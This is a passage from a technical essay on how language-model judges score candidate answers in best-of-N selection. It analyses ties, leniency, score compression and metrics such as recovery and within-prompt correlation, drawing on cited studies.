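Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reached a similar conclusion about generators that keep trying until an answer passes a check, such as a set of software tests. If the check sometimes passes wrong answers, more attempts can't make those mistakes rarer, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing is used. When they also counted the harm done by wrong answers that pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

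The invented figure of 75% is high, but real judges also accept many wrong answers. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language-model judges on Llama 3.1 70B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These judges accepted or rejected each answer instead of scoring it from 1 to 5. Taken together, they accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At those rates, a generator that is right 40% of the time on a prompt would have a limit of 55%. The judges' mistakes also overlapped, as a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

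These rates depend on the generator as well as the judge, so a tester has to measure them again when the generator changes. Iyengar found a large difference between generators with software tests. The original tests for a set of short programming problems passed 1.5% of the faulty programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model that makes fewer mistakes.

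### Choosing one winner or ranking a whole list

Random tie-breaking matters much less when the aim is to put a long list in order. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) examined the questionnaires that homelessness services in St. Louis use to decide which households most need help. Several households can get the same score. The study used three sets of 325, 698 and 561 households, with two questionnaire scores for each household. For each set and score, the researchers broke the ties at random ten times and compared the resulting orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was above 0.98 for every pair of orders.

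The ties were in questionnaire scores, not in ratings by a language model. When Pokharel and colleagues had two small language models rank the same households through pairwise comparisons, the rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at only 0.03 to 0.48. They varied far more between runs than random tie-breaking could make the questionnaire rankings vary.

A correlation above 0.98 is also compatible with great uncertainty about who comes first. Breaking a tie moves a household only within its own group of equal scores, which is a short distance in a list of hundreds. If n items fall into equal groups of b tied items, two random tie-breakings have an expected correlation of

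> 1 − (b² − 1) / (n² − 1)

For 325 households in 13 groups of 25, the expected correlation between the two orders is 0.994, but they put the same household first only one time in 25. Best-of-N selection uses only the first place, so a high correlation over the whole list doesn't show that the two orders would select the same answer. Best-of-N lists are also much shorter, and for ten answers in two groups of five, the expected correlation is only 0.76.

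Ma and Cheng found that, on one dataset, a recommender system called ITR gave the top score to an average of 5.3 out of 101 items. When ties tended to be broken in favor of the hidden item, that item came first in 60.6% of cases. Averaging over the ties cut this to 14.2%, but the share of cases in which the hidden item was in the top ten hardly changed, falling from 81.5% to 80.8%.

Ties can also distort comparisons of whole rankings. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) examines a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top of a list. Of the sets of search engine results submitted to a series of public tests between 2009 and 2014, 77% contained ties. Different ways of breaking them sometimes produced very different similarity scores. Sorting tied documents by their identification numbers made rankings look more alike than they were, because it put the same documents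 in the same order in both lists.

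## Why judges give most answers a high score

Several answers can share the top score for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The judge may be lenient, it may use only a narrow part of the scale, the scale may have too few possible scores, or the answers may be equally good.

### Four ways to arrive at a tie

In the invented examples below, the deserved scores are those that a careful outside marker would give on a scale of 1 to 5.

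| Reason for the tie | Deserved scores | Judge's scores | Sign in the data | Remedy that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leniency | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 5, 5 | The judge's average is well above the outside marker's | A harder requirement for the top score |
| Compression | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | Good and bad answers get nearly the same average | A description of what each score requires, or pairwise comparison |
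| Too few distinct values | 2.1, 3.2, 4.6, 4.9 | 2, 3, 5, 5 | Scores cover the whole scale, but answers close in quality tie | A finer score |
| Equally good answers | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Reference labels in the tied set are equal | None, or more varied candidates |

Leniency produces ties when it raises several answers to the top score. A judge that adds a point to scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is lenient, but its scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 still rank the answers correctly.

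Statistical models from educational testing separate these effects. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to ratings of summaries:

> log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

P(c) is the probability that a rater gives the score c. The other terms are the summary's quality θ, the rater's severity ρ, the difficulty δ of scoring well on a given aspect of quality, and the threshold τ_c between the scores c and c + 1. A score of c + 1 is more likely than c when θ − ρ − δ is above τ_c.

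Suppose δ is 0 and the four thresholds on a five-point scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A judge with a severity of 0 will most likely give a 3 to an answer of quality 0 and a 4 to an answer of quality 1. A lenient judge with a severity of −3 is just as sensitive to quality but will most likely give both answers a 5. A judge that compresses has two neighbouring thresholds that are far apart. If a 4 is its most likely score for any quality between −4 and 4, it will most likely give both answers a 4.

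Judges that differ widely in how high they score can still rank answers about equally well. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their average marks differed by up to 219 points, but all 12 correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56. Subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, cut the typical error from 191 points to 160. This kind of correction helps when there is a pass mark, but not in best-of-N selection, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ties in place.

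Compression can occur anywhere on the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges' ratings clustered towards the middle rather than the extremes. On average, Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points higher than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this is a statistical artefact, since the essays with the highest human marks include some that people marked too generously. A check on a set of English essays avoided the artefact by using two independent human marks for each essay. Compression remained on two of the four essay tasks, was absent on one and was reversed on the other.

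A wider scale can help show whether a judge is compressing its scores or the original scale has too few scores to choose from. If a judge gives several answers 5 out of 5 but spreads them between 7 and 10 on a ten-point scale, the short scale probably caused the ties. If it gives them all a 9 on the wider scale, it is compressing its scores.

A judge that gives every answer a 5 produces the same scores whether nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so identifying equally good answers requires reference labels.

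### An answer seen on its own

A judge that sees one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, using 5,000 prompts from a public collection, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Twelve language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, three of them trained as judges, rated each answer alone on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The researchers sampled ten ratings per answer, or 100,000 per judge, on each scale.

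On the ten-point scale, preferred answers often averaged above 8, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Some judges, including Qwen 2.5 70B and the specially trained Selene-1, gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8. The ratings were also noisy enough to easily hide a small difference in quality. When rating the same answer repeatedly, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time.

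These averages are better evidence of compression than of leniency. A rejected answer may still deserve a 7 if both answers in the pair were good. But the better and worse answers got such similar scores that they often tied.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers seem strong on their own, so a judge without a reference answer (a known good answer to compare against) gives generous scores by default. This is plausible, but none of their judges had reference answers, so we can't tell from the ratings what difference reference answers would have made.

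*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) varied the reference solution given to models marking answers to school and textbook physics questions. The models had no solution, a correct one, or a deliberately false one. Gemini's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.845 with no solution and at 0.744 with the false one. In a separate group of cases, models given the false solution gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from it. A reference can change scores a great deal, but Gemini also marked these questions well without one.

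Judges given a correct reference answer can still differ in how strict they are. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 mathematics gradings by each of three judges that were given the correct answer. Gemma-2-27b never rejected a correct answer but had a false positive rate of 15%. GPT-4o had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10%. All the errors concerned units of measurement.

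GPT-4o was also strict in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions with official answers, where its false negative rate was 10.8%. Most of these errors occurred when the official answer was short and the judged answer was more specific. But GPT-4o also often passed generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

### Rubrics that reward relevance and tone

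A fluent wrong answer can earn most of the points under some rubrics. For example, the additive prompt that Zhou and colleagues used gives points for answers that are "well-organized and helpful" or "engaging, and insightful", but its criteria never mention correctness. The prompt also tells the judge that its score "should depend exactly on the rubric", which discourages taking off points for a wrong final number unless the judge takes words such as "useful" to imply correctness.

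The rubric is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because the judges were also lenient under the plain JETTS prompt, which lists accuracy among the things to consider and gives no points for tone.

A much stricter rubric also failed to prevent high scores in a study of research-level mathematics. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) reserved a 10 for completely correct and rigorous solutions and set a 3 or 4 for those with significant errors. Their prompt also told the judge to work through the problem itself first. Two Qwen3 judges still gave mostly scores near 10.

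The researchers also tried a prompt with a scale of 0 to 7 and one for judging only whether the solution was correct. When they averaged 64 ratings per solution, all three prompts produced almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. But they ran this comparison only on the two GPT-OSS judges, whose scores weren't clustered near the top, so it doesn't show whether another prompt would have helped the Qwen3 judges.

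Some leniency remains even when the rubric is a list of exact facts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test with 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. An answer that lacked a claim usually had a sentence that said something else about the same sub-topic. The judge wrongly accepted more often than it wrongly rejected, and its errors clustered on particular questions.

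Multi-part rubrics are also prone to halo, the tendency of a good general impression to raise every sub-score. The additive prompt asks for all five points at once, which allows this to happen. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between sub-scores that the essays' overall quality didn't explain. Among the cheaper judges, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when each of the five marking criteria had a separate call. Trained human markers also show halo, and there was no credible evidence that the judges showed more of it.

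### Errors that the judge does not find

A judge may give a wrong answer a high score because it fails to detect the mistake. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges on 21 kinds of task in *Do Before You Judge*. The judges marked answers from three other models as correct or incorrect, and also answered the same questions.

All 11 judges called too many answers correct, exceeding the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. The excess was 1 to 7 points on GSM8k (school mathematics problems), 11 to 22 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), and 23 to 36 on a writing task with human preferences as labels. The differences between tasks come partly from the answers, because a judge can't accept many wrong answers when nearly all are right.

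The judges appeared to rate answers much more accurately on questions they could answer themselves. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it answered correctly and 33% on the rest. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts.

This comparison is misleading, however, because the models that wrote the answers also tend to fail on questions the judge can't solve. A judge that accepts every answer does nothing to distinguish right from wrong, yet its F1 is 95% when 90% of the answers are right and 33% when 20% are. Lin and colleagues found that the correctness of the answer mattered more than whether the judge could solve the question. Judges generally did well on right answers and badly on wrong ones, whether or not they could solve the question themselves.

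Judges also often seem to leave relevant knowledge unused when they simply read someone else's answer. Under ordinary prompting, how well a judge answered a question was weakly correlated with how well it judged answers to that question. When the judge used its own answer as the reference, the correlation rose by 0.35 on average.

Harder problems make errors harder to spot. In Son and colleagues' study, the difference between judges' average scores for right and wrong solutions shrank sharply as problems became harder, though some difference remained even on problems the judge model almost never solved.

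The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above its average for the problem but that their own alternative method had scored below average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to check the solution, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning. For example, one solution assumed that every tree (a connected network without loops) could be built by adding the last point in one of two ways, but neither way produces a star with that point at its centre. These percentages cover only the mistakes that the alternative method caught, not all of the judge's mistakes.

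### Candidates from the same generator

Ten answers from one generator usually share its tone, layout and typical length, so a judge sees fewer differences between them. Zhou and colleagues give this as a likely reason small judges look better on RewardBench, an older benchmark that pairs answers from different generators, than on JETTS. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version of a judge called Skywork-Critic is only 4% less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version. When the two compared pairs of answers in JETTS, the smaller version's normalized helpfulness was 0.039 and the larger version's was 0.177.

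The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in the number of candidates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a single generator. It also concerns pairwise judgments, which produce far fewer ties than single ratings. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found more bias in its judges on a dataset of general preferences than on one of factual questions, and suggests this may be because answers in the preference dataset differ less in quality.

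A more direct test would have the same judge rate ten answers from one generator and ten from several, with the same number of correct answers in each set. If similarity between answers causes ties, the set from several generators should have fewer. Fewer ties wouldn't necessarily mean the judge chooses better answers, because it might be separating them by style.

### Judges that accept right answers and wrong ones

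Developers train chat models partly on people's preferences, which may incline the models to approve of whatever they read. Personality tests provided an early sign of this. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gave models 50 statements, some describing a trait and others its opposite, so agreeing with both kinds is a contradiction. On the five-point scale, the average contradiction was close to zero for people, 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and 0.6 for GPT-4, although GPT-4's figure was not statistically significant.

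Agreeing with statements about oneself is different from approving an answer, and the result doesn't show that preference training was responsible. To test that, researchers would need to compare the same model's verdicts before and after the training. The studies of judges described here measured finished models, so they show how strongly judges lean towards acceptance but not why.

The lean toward approval can be very strong. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Six of the models had written the feedback, and human experts had labelled it as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, so the judges tended to miss the same mistakes.

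Ordinary accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right 90.7% of the time, which is less often than a judge that accepts everything (92.5%).

*Judging the Judges* (2024) provides a simple model of such behaviour. A judge applies the marking criteria properly with probability P_c. Otherwise it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P₊ whether or not the answer is right. This gives

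> share of right answers accepted = P_c + (1 − P_c) P₊
>
> share of wrong answers rejected = P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊)

Adding the two lines gives 1 + P_c, so the measured rates determine both probabilities. The table shows the results for the code feedback, the competition mathematics that Iyengar analysed, and *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), a test in which judges decide whether code has reproduced a chart correctly.

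| Judge and task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | P_c | P₊ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge at the 96% and 25% limits, code feedback | 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code feedback | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1, charts | 98.1% | 9.4% | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Iyengar's eight judges together, competition mathematics | 93.1% | 49.3% | 0.42 | 0.88 |

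According to this model, a judge at the limits that Jain and colleagues report applies the criteria to about a fifth of the feedback and approves nearly all the rest. Real judges probably don't separate checking from guessing so neatly, but P₊ is far above one half in every row. Of the judges in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback and accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback.

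A judge at those limits accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. The most lenient judge in the earlier calculation of how success changes with the number of candidates was almost the same, and its success rate stopped improving at 46%.

Counts of errors are harder to interpret than these rates. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers. That share depends on the proportion of wrong answers in the test, because more wrong answers give a judge more chances to accept one.

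### How much leniency varies between models

In Son and colleagues' mathematics study, judges given the same prompt and the same solutions scored them differently. Each of the 70 original problems had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, four correct and five wrong. The judges scored each solution from 1 to 10. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used much of the scale, while Qwen3-30B and especially Qwen3-235B put most of their scores near 10, which was too generous because half of the solutions were wrong.

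Despite the crowding, Qwen3-235B distinguished right solutions from wrong ones about as well as GPT-OSS-20B did. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong solution, it rated the right one higher 69.5% of the time, counting each tie as half, compared with 69.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But its top-ranked solution was right only 62.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. A judge can therefore separate right from wrong fairly well across a whole set and still have trouble picking the best answer. These results used 64 scores per solution from each judge, so a single rating from the same models would carry less information.

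Judges can also be harsher than people. In Sunkavalli's study, 11 of the 12 judges gave the Portuguese essays lower average marks than the human reference, and only Llama 3.3 70B gave higher ones. On the English essays, all 11 judges tested were harsher than two trained markers on every task. If preference training does encourage approval, its effect evidently depends on the task.

A model's leniency can also change between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than the original Nova Lite. A rule chosen for one version, such as accepting any answer rated 8 or more, may accept a very different share of answers after an update.

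### When a high score is not a mistake

All these comparisons treat the outside mark as correct, but sometimes more than one rating is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate. For example, people may reasonably disagree about how helpful a long answer is, because some want the detail and others don't.

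The usual method, forced choice, makes each rater pick one score. Guerdan and colleagues compare it with asking for a response set, which contains every score the rater considers reasonable. Suppose a person and a judge would both give an answer a response set of 4 and 5. If the person usually picks the lower score and the judge the higher, forced choice makes the judge look lenient, even though their response sets are the same.

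This can affect which judge a tester prefers. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate online comments for toxicity. The judge that ranked best under common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for a comment to have several reasonable ratings.

The argument is strongest for qualities such as helpfulness, and much weaker for a math problem with one right answer. A judge using a rubric about correctness can't reasonably give full marks to a solution that counts 14 squares when there are 19.

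A tie can be a problem even when several ratings are defensible. Suppose one answer could reasonably get a 4 or a 5 and another a 3 or a 4. A judge that gives both a 4 has made no error on either, but a person who saw the two side by side might clearly prefer the first.

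## How to test whether a judge can pick the best answer

Defensible ratings can still tie, so a test for best-of-N selection has to measure which answers the judge picks. This requires reference labels for several answers to each prompt. It also requires carefully chosen answers, because an easy set can raise the result as much as a better judge would.

### Running the test

A good test uses candidates like those the judge will face in use, with real prompts, the same generator and sampling settings, and the same number of answers per prompt. Weak answers make selection look easy. Landesberg's main analysis left out one deliberately bad answer per test prompt. Adding these answers back raised the judge's share of the possible gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. Planted mistakes can have a similar effect. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues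 (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models had more trouble catching factual errors that generators made unprompted than errors the generators were told to make.

The next step is to draw prompts at random and label every candidate for each one. Testing whether a judge can choose between answers requires labels for several answers to the same prompt, so it is better to label four answers to each of 500 prompts than one answer to each of 2,000. With labels for a random 10% of Landesberg's 5,000 prompts, the estimate of that 21.0% share was 23.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3% to 29.1%. With all the labels, the interval ran from 18.8% to 23.2%. About 500 prompts are therefore enough to tell a weak judge from a good one, but not to separate two similar judges. In Landesberg's simulations, choosing prompts where the judge's top two scores were close gave a noisier estimate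 than random sampling, with 1.2 times the variance when a quarter of the prompts had labels and twice the variance when half did.

The tester then runs the judge with the model version, prompt and settings planned for live use, keeps the raw scores, and counts how many candidates share the highest score for each prompt. Many papers instead report the share of pairs that tie, which doesn't show whether the ties are at the top. For example, scores of 85, 85, 70 and 60 contain only one tied pair out of six, but it is for first place, while scores of 90, 80, 80 and 80 contain three tied pairs and still have a clear winner.

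*IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that rate research ideas, reports how often 21 of them give tied scores. Judges limited to whole numbers often gave both ideas exactly the same score in more than 40–60% of pairs. The benchmark also counts near ties, where the scores differ by less than 0.1 after rescaling. Near ties are worth counting for a reward model because it almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, but the difference may be smaller than the noise in its scores.

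### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

The main result of the test is recovery, the judge's gain over a random pick as a share of the largest gain possible:

> recovery = (judge − random) / (oracle − random)

All three terms are average labels over the test prompts. When several answers to a prompt tie for the top score, the judge's term uses the average label of those answers, which is what picking one of them at random would give on average. A recovery of 0 means the judge is no better than chance, and 1 means it chooses as well as the oracle.

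In the earlier example of four answers rated 5, 5, 5 and 4, the average label is 0.763 in the tied set and 0.7425 over all four, and the oracle gets 0.90:

> (0.763 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425) ≈ 0.13

With many prompts, it is better to average each term across prompts and then divide once, because dividing prompt by prompt would give zero over zero wherever all the candidates are equally good.

Recovery differs from the normalized helpfulness of Zhou and colleagues only in that its baseline is a random pick instead of the greedy answer. On DeepSeek-Math's answers to the MATH problems, SFR-Judge 70B with the plain prompt has a helpfulness of 0.22 and a recovery of 0.26, while Prometheus 7B has a helpfulness of −0.05 and a recovery of 0.006. If greedy answers are available, a tester should report both measures, because recovery shows whether the judge picks better than chance and helpfulness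 shows whether its picks improve on the greedy answer.

Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picks the candidate with the best label. In the example it is one third, because a random draw decides among three answers. It is easy to explain, but it counts every miss equally. Picking an answer labeled 0.89 when the best is labeled 0.90 lowers accuracy as much as picking one labeled 0.10.

### Why correlation over all prompts misleads

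A more common check puts all the judge's scores in one column and all the labels in another, and computes the correlation between them. The result can be high even if the judge can't tell two answers to the same prompt apart. Here is an invented example with three prompts and two answers to each, scored from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Label | Judge's score | Label minus prompt average | Score minus prompt average |
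| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 80 | +5 | −5 |
| A | 80 | 90 | −5 | +5 |
| B | 60 | 60 | +5 | +5 |
| B | 50 | 50 | −5 | −5 |
| C | 30 | 25 | +5 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 25 | −5 | 0 |

The correlation between labels and scores is 0.97, but the judge picks the worse answer to A and the better answer to B, and it ties on C. Its picks have an expected label of 55, the same as random picks, so its recovery is zero.

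The high correlation comes from the prompts. Answers to A are good, answers to C are poor, and the judge's average for each prompt matches the average label. This knowledge is no help in choosing between two answers to A. To see how much of a correlation is of this kind, split every score and every label into two parts, the average for its prompt and the difference from that average. The covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation, then splits as well:

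> overall covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + covariance of the differences

Selection depends only on the differences, since subtracting the same number from all of a prompt's scores doesn't change their order. The within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between the last two columns of the table, is zero here.

Correlation over all prompts is still a reasonable check when the aim is to compare models by their average scores on many prompts, because errors in scoring single answers tend to cancel out.

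### GPT-5 as a judge of 5,000 prompts

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For each prompt, GPT-5 rated four candidate answers one at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. Its instructions were to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and to return only a whole number.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation over all prompts | 0.47 |
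| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with equal scores | 67% |
| Prompts with a top tie | 99% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The appendix gives the 99% figure for a subsample of 500 prompts. A random pick would find the best of four answers about 25% of the time, so GPT-5 beat chance by less than seven percentage points. When it gave two answers different scores, it agreed with the labels on 67.6% of pairs. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%.

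Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These shares make it possible to work out how much of the 0.47 comes from telling answers to the same prompt apart:

> overall = between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

"Between" is the correlation of the prompt averages, and "within" is the within-prompt correlation. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. A judge with the same prompt averages but no ability to choose between answers would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one whose score differences between answers matched the labels perfectly would have only 0.63. The usual check therefore hardly reflects how well a judge chooses between answers to the same prompt.

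The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations is smaller when the labels vary mostly within prompts. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where only 30% of the variance in the labels was between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, but recovery was still only 30%.

### Near-duplicate candidates and coarse scores

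The choice of candidates is one of two features of the main test that might have produced some of the ties. Two of the four answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. The two answers produced with the same model and instructions are probably similar, so the judge may be right to give them the same score. If it does, the top score will be tied on any prompt where they are the best two answers.

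They can't explain most of the ties, however. They make up one pair in six, so even if they always tied, about 60% of the other pairs would have to tie to give an average of 67%. The effect on top ties could be larger, but dropping one of the two answers would remove a top tie only if no other answer shared the top score. A prompt where only two answers share the top score has at most two tied pairs. The average prompt had four, so at most about half of the prompts can be of this kind, and roughly half or more would still have a top tie.

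Near-duplicates are normal in best-of-N selection, where one generator writes all the candidates. Landesberg also ran a small pilot of this kind, with Llama 3.3 70B writing four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but 69.4% of pairs tied and recovery was 2.2%. Twenty-four prompts are too few to rely on. The interval of about six points either way for 500 prompts would widen to about 27 points either way for 24, if uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, as it usually does.

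The second feature is the coarseness of the scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible values, roughly the number of multiples of five between 0 and 100. To test whether coarse scores were to blame, Landesberg rounded them to 20 levels and repeated the analysis on 3,741 of the prompts. Recovery stayed at 20.7%, and the share of tied pairs went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The test would have been informative only if the original scores had been finer, because rounding to 20 levels barely changes scores that already take about 20 values.

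Other evidence suggests that the number of levels matters less than how the judge uses them. Four scores drawn independently and evenly from 20 values would tie for the top less than 10% of the time. Top ties on 99% of prompts mean that the scores for a single prompt must be bunched on a few neighbouring values, which is compression. Landesberg also calculated the effect of coarseness alone on a judge with a fixed amount of noise. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. By this calculation, using 20 levels lowers recovery by less than three percentage points, though Landesberg calls them a meaningful bottleneck, while using five lowers it by about 17.

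### Five judges on the same prompts

Landesberg then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
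| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

The best judge recovered more than two thirds of the possible gain, so single ratings can work well. All five models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and a current judge may do better.

The labels are a reason for caution about the top row. They came with the dataset as finished numbers between 0 and 1, and Landesberg doesn't state which people or models produced them. GPT-5.2's overall correlation of 0.87 is far above the 0.47 of GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company. GPT-5.2 may be a much better judge, but if a similar model produced the labels, part of its high correlation would come from the similarity between the two models.

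The number of ties doesn't predict recovery well here either. Claude Sonnet 4 tied slightly more pairs than Gemini 2.5 Flash but recovered twice as much. The overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, so it has some use for comparing judges on the same data. But it doesn't show how much a judge recovers, because a judge with the same correlation of 0.47 could be much better or much worse at picking the best answer on other prompts.

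The within-prompt correlation is a closer guide to the size of recovery, and in an idealised case the two are equal. Suppose the labels for a prompt follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so do the judge's scores, with a correlation of ρ and no ties. An answer with a score of s then has an expected label of ρ × s. The judge picks the answer with the highest score, so the expected label of its pick is ρ times the expected maximum score. The oracle picks the answer with the highest label, so the expected label of its pick is the expected maximum label, which equals the expected maximum score. Dividing the judge's expected label by the oracle's gives a recovery of ρ.

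For all five judges and for GPT-5 in the main test, recovery is within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg attributes GPT-5's six-point shortfall mainly to ties. But Claude Sonnet 4 tied on 60% of pairs and its recovery was six points above its correlation, so ties don't always push recovery below the correlation. Landesberg suggests that choosing among four answers becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. A tester who has the labels needed to compute this correlation can compute recovery directly.

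### Recalibration leaves ties in place

Developers often correct a judge's scores by fitting them to labels. If answers that the judge scores 85 have an average label of 0.72, the corrected score for all of them is 0.72. The usual method, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two scores. The correction can fix leniency on average, which helps estimate how good a generator is.

Isotonic regression can't improve selection. If two candidates both score 85, both scores become 0.72 and the candidates still tie. It never reverses the order of two candidates, but it can create new ties by mapping neighbouring scores to the same value. When Landesberg tried it on all five judges, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the correlation would think the judge had become much better at picking the best answer.

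A correction can break ties if it uses something besides the score. When Landesberg added answer length, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but agreement with the labels on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points. The correction now gave tied answers different scores based on their length, which is only loosely related to quality.

### Failure, half right or success

Researchers score ties in several ways, and the choice can make the same judge look poor or excellent. Malik and colleagues give the judge four candidates for most prompts, only one of them right, and have it rate each from 1 to 10. If the right answer ties with one other for the top score, the judge gets half a point. It gets a third of a point for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. This partial credit equals the chance of getting the right answer by picking at random from the tied candidates.

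*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) used the same benchmark and rating prompt but counted every tie as wrong. Under this rule, GPT-5.4 scored 71.7%, with ties on 20.4% of prompts. If all of these ties were for the top score, the other conventions would give the results below. Two of the results are ranges because Lail and Markham don't report how many of the tied sets contain the right answer.

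| Treatment of a tie | Judge that always ties all four | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 0% | 71.7% |
| Shared credit | 25% | 71.7% to 81.9% |
| Success if the right answer is in the tied set | 100% | 71.7% to 92.1% |
| Left out of the count | No result | 90.1% |

Counting ties as successes gives the judge the highest possible score. A tester who breaks ties by keeping the first answer would do this by accident here, because the benchmark lists the right answer first. Leaving ties out also hides how much they reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary single ratings were about as accurate as scores averaged over the judge's probabilities on pairs where the single ratings did not tie. The averaged scores were more accurate overall because they also did better than chance on the pairs that the single ratings tied.

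The choice of rule also affects comparisons between methods. When Lail and Markham averaged eight ratings per answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy under the strict rule rose 9.8 points to 81.5%, and ties fell to 4.5%. With shared credit, accuracy from single ratings might already have been 81.9%, so the gain from averaging could be anywhere from about zero to 12 points. Shared credit is the more relevant rule for a user who breaks ties at random.

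*Time to REFLECT* applies the strict rule to agents that search for evidence and write reports. The researchers planted one error in a copy of an agent's work, and the judge had to score the original higher than the copy. On 140 pairs with errors in the agent's reasoning, the best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 45.7%, while Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on none.

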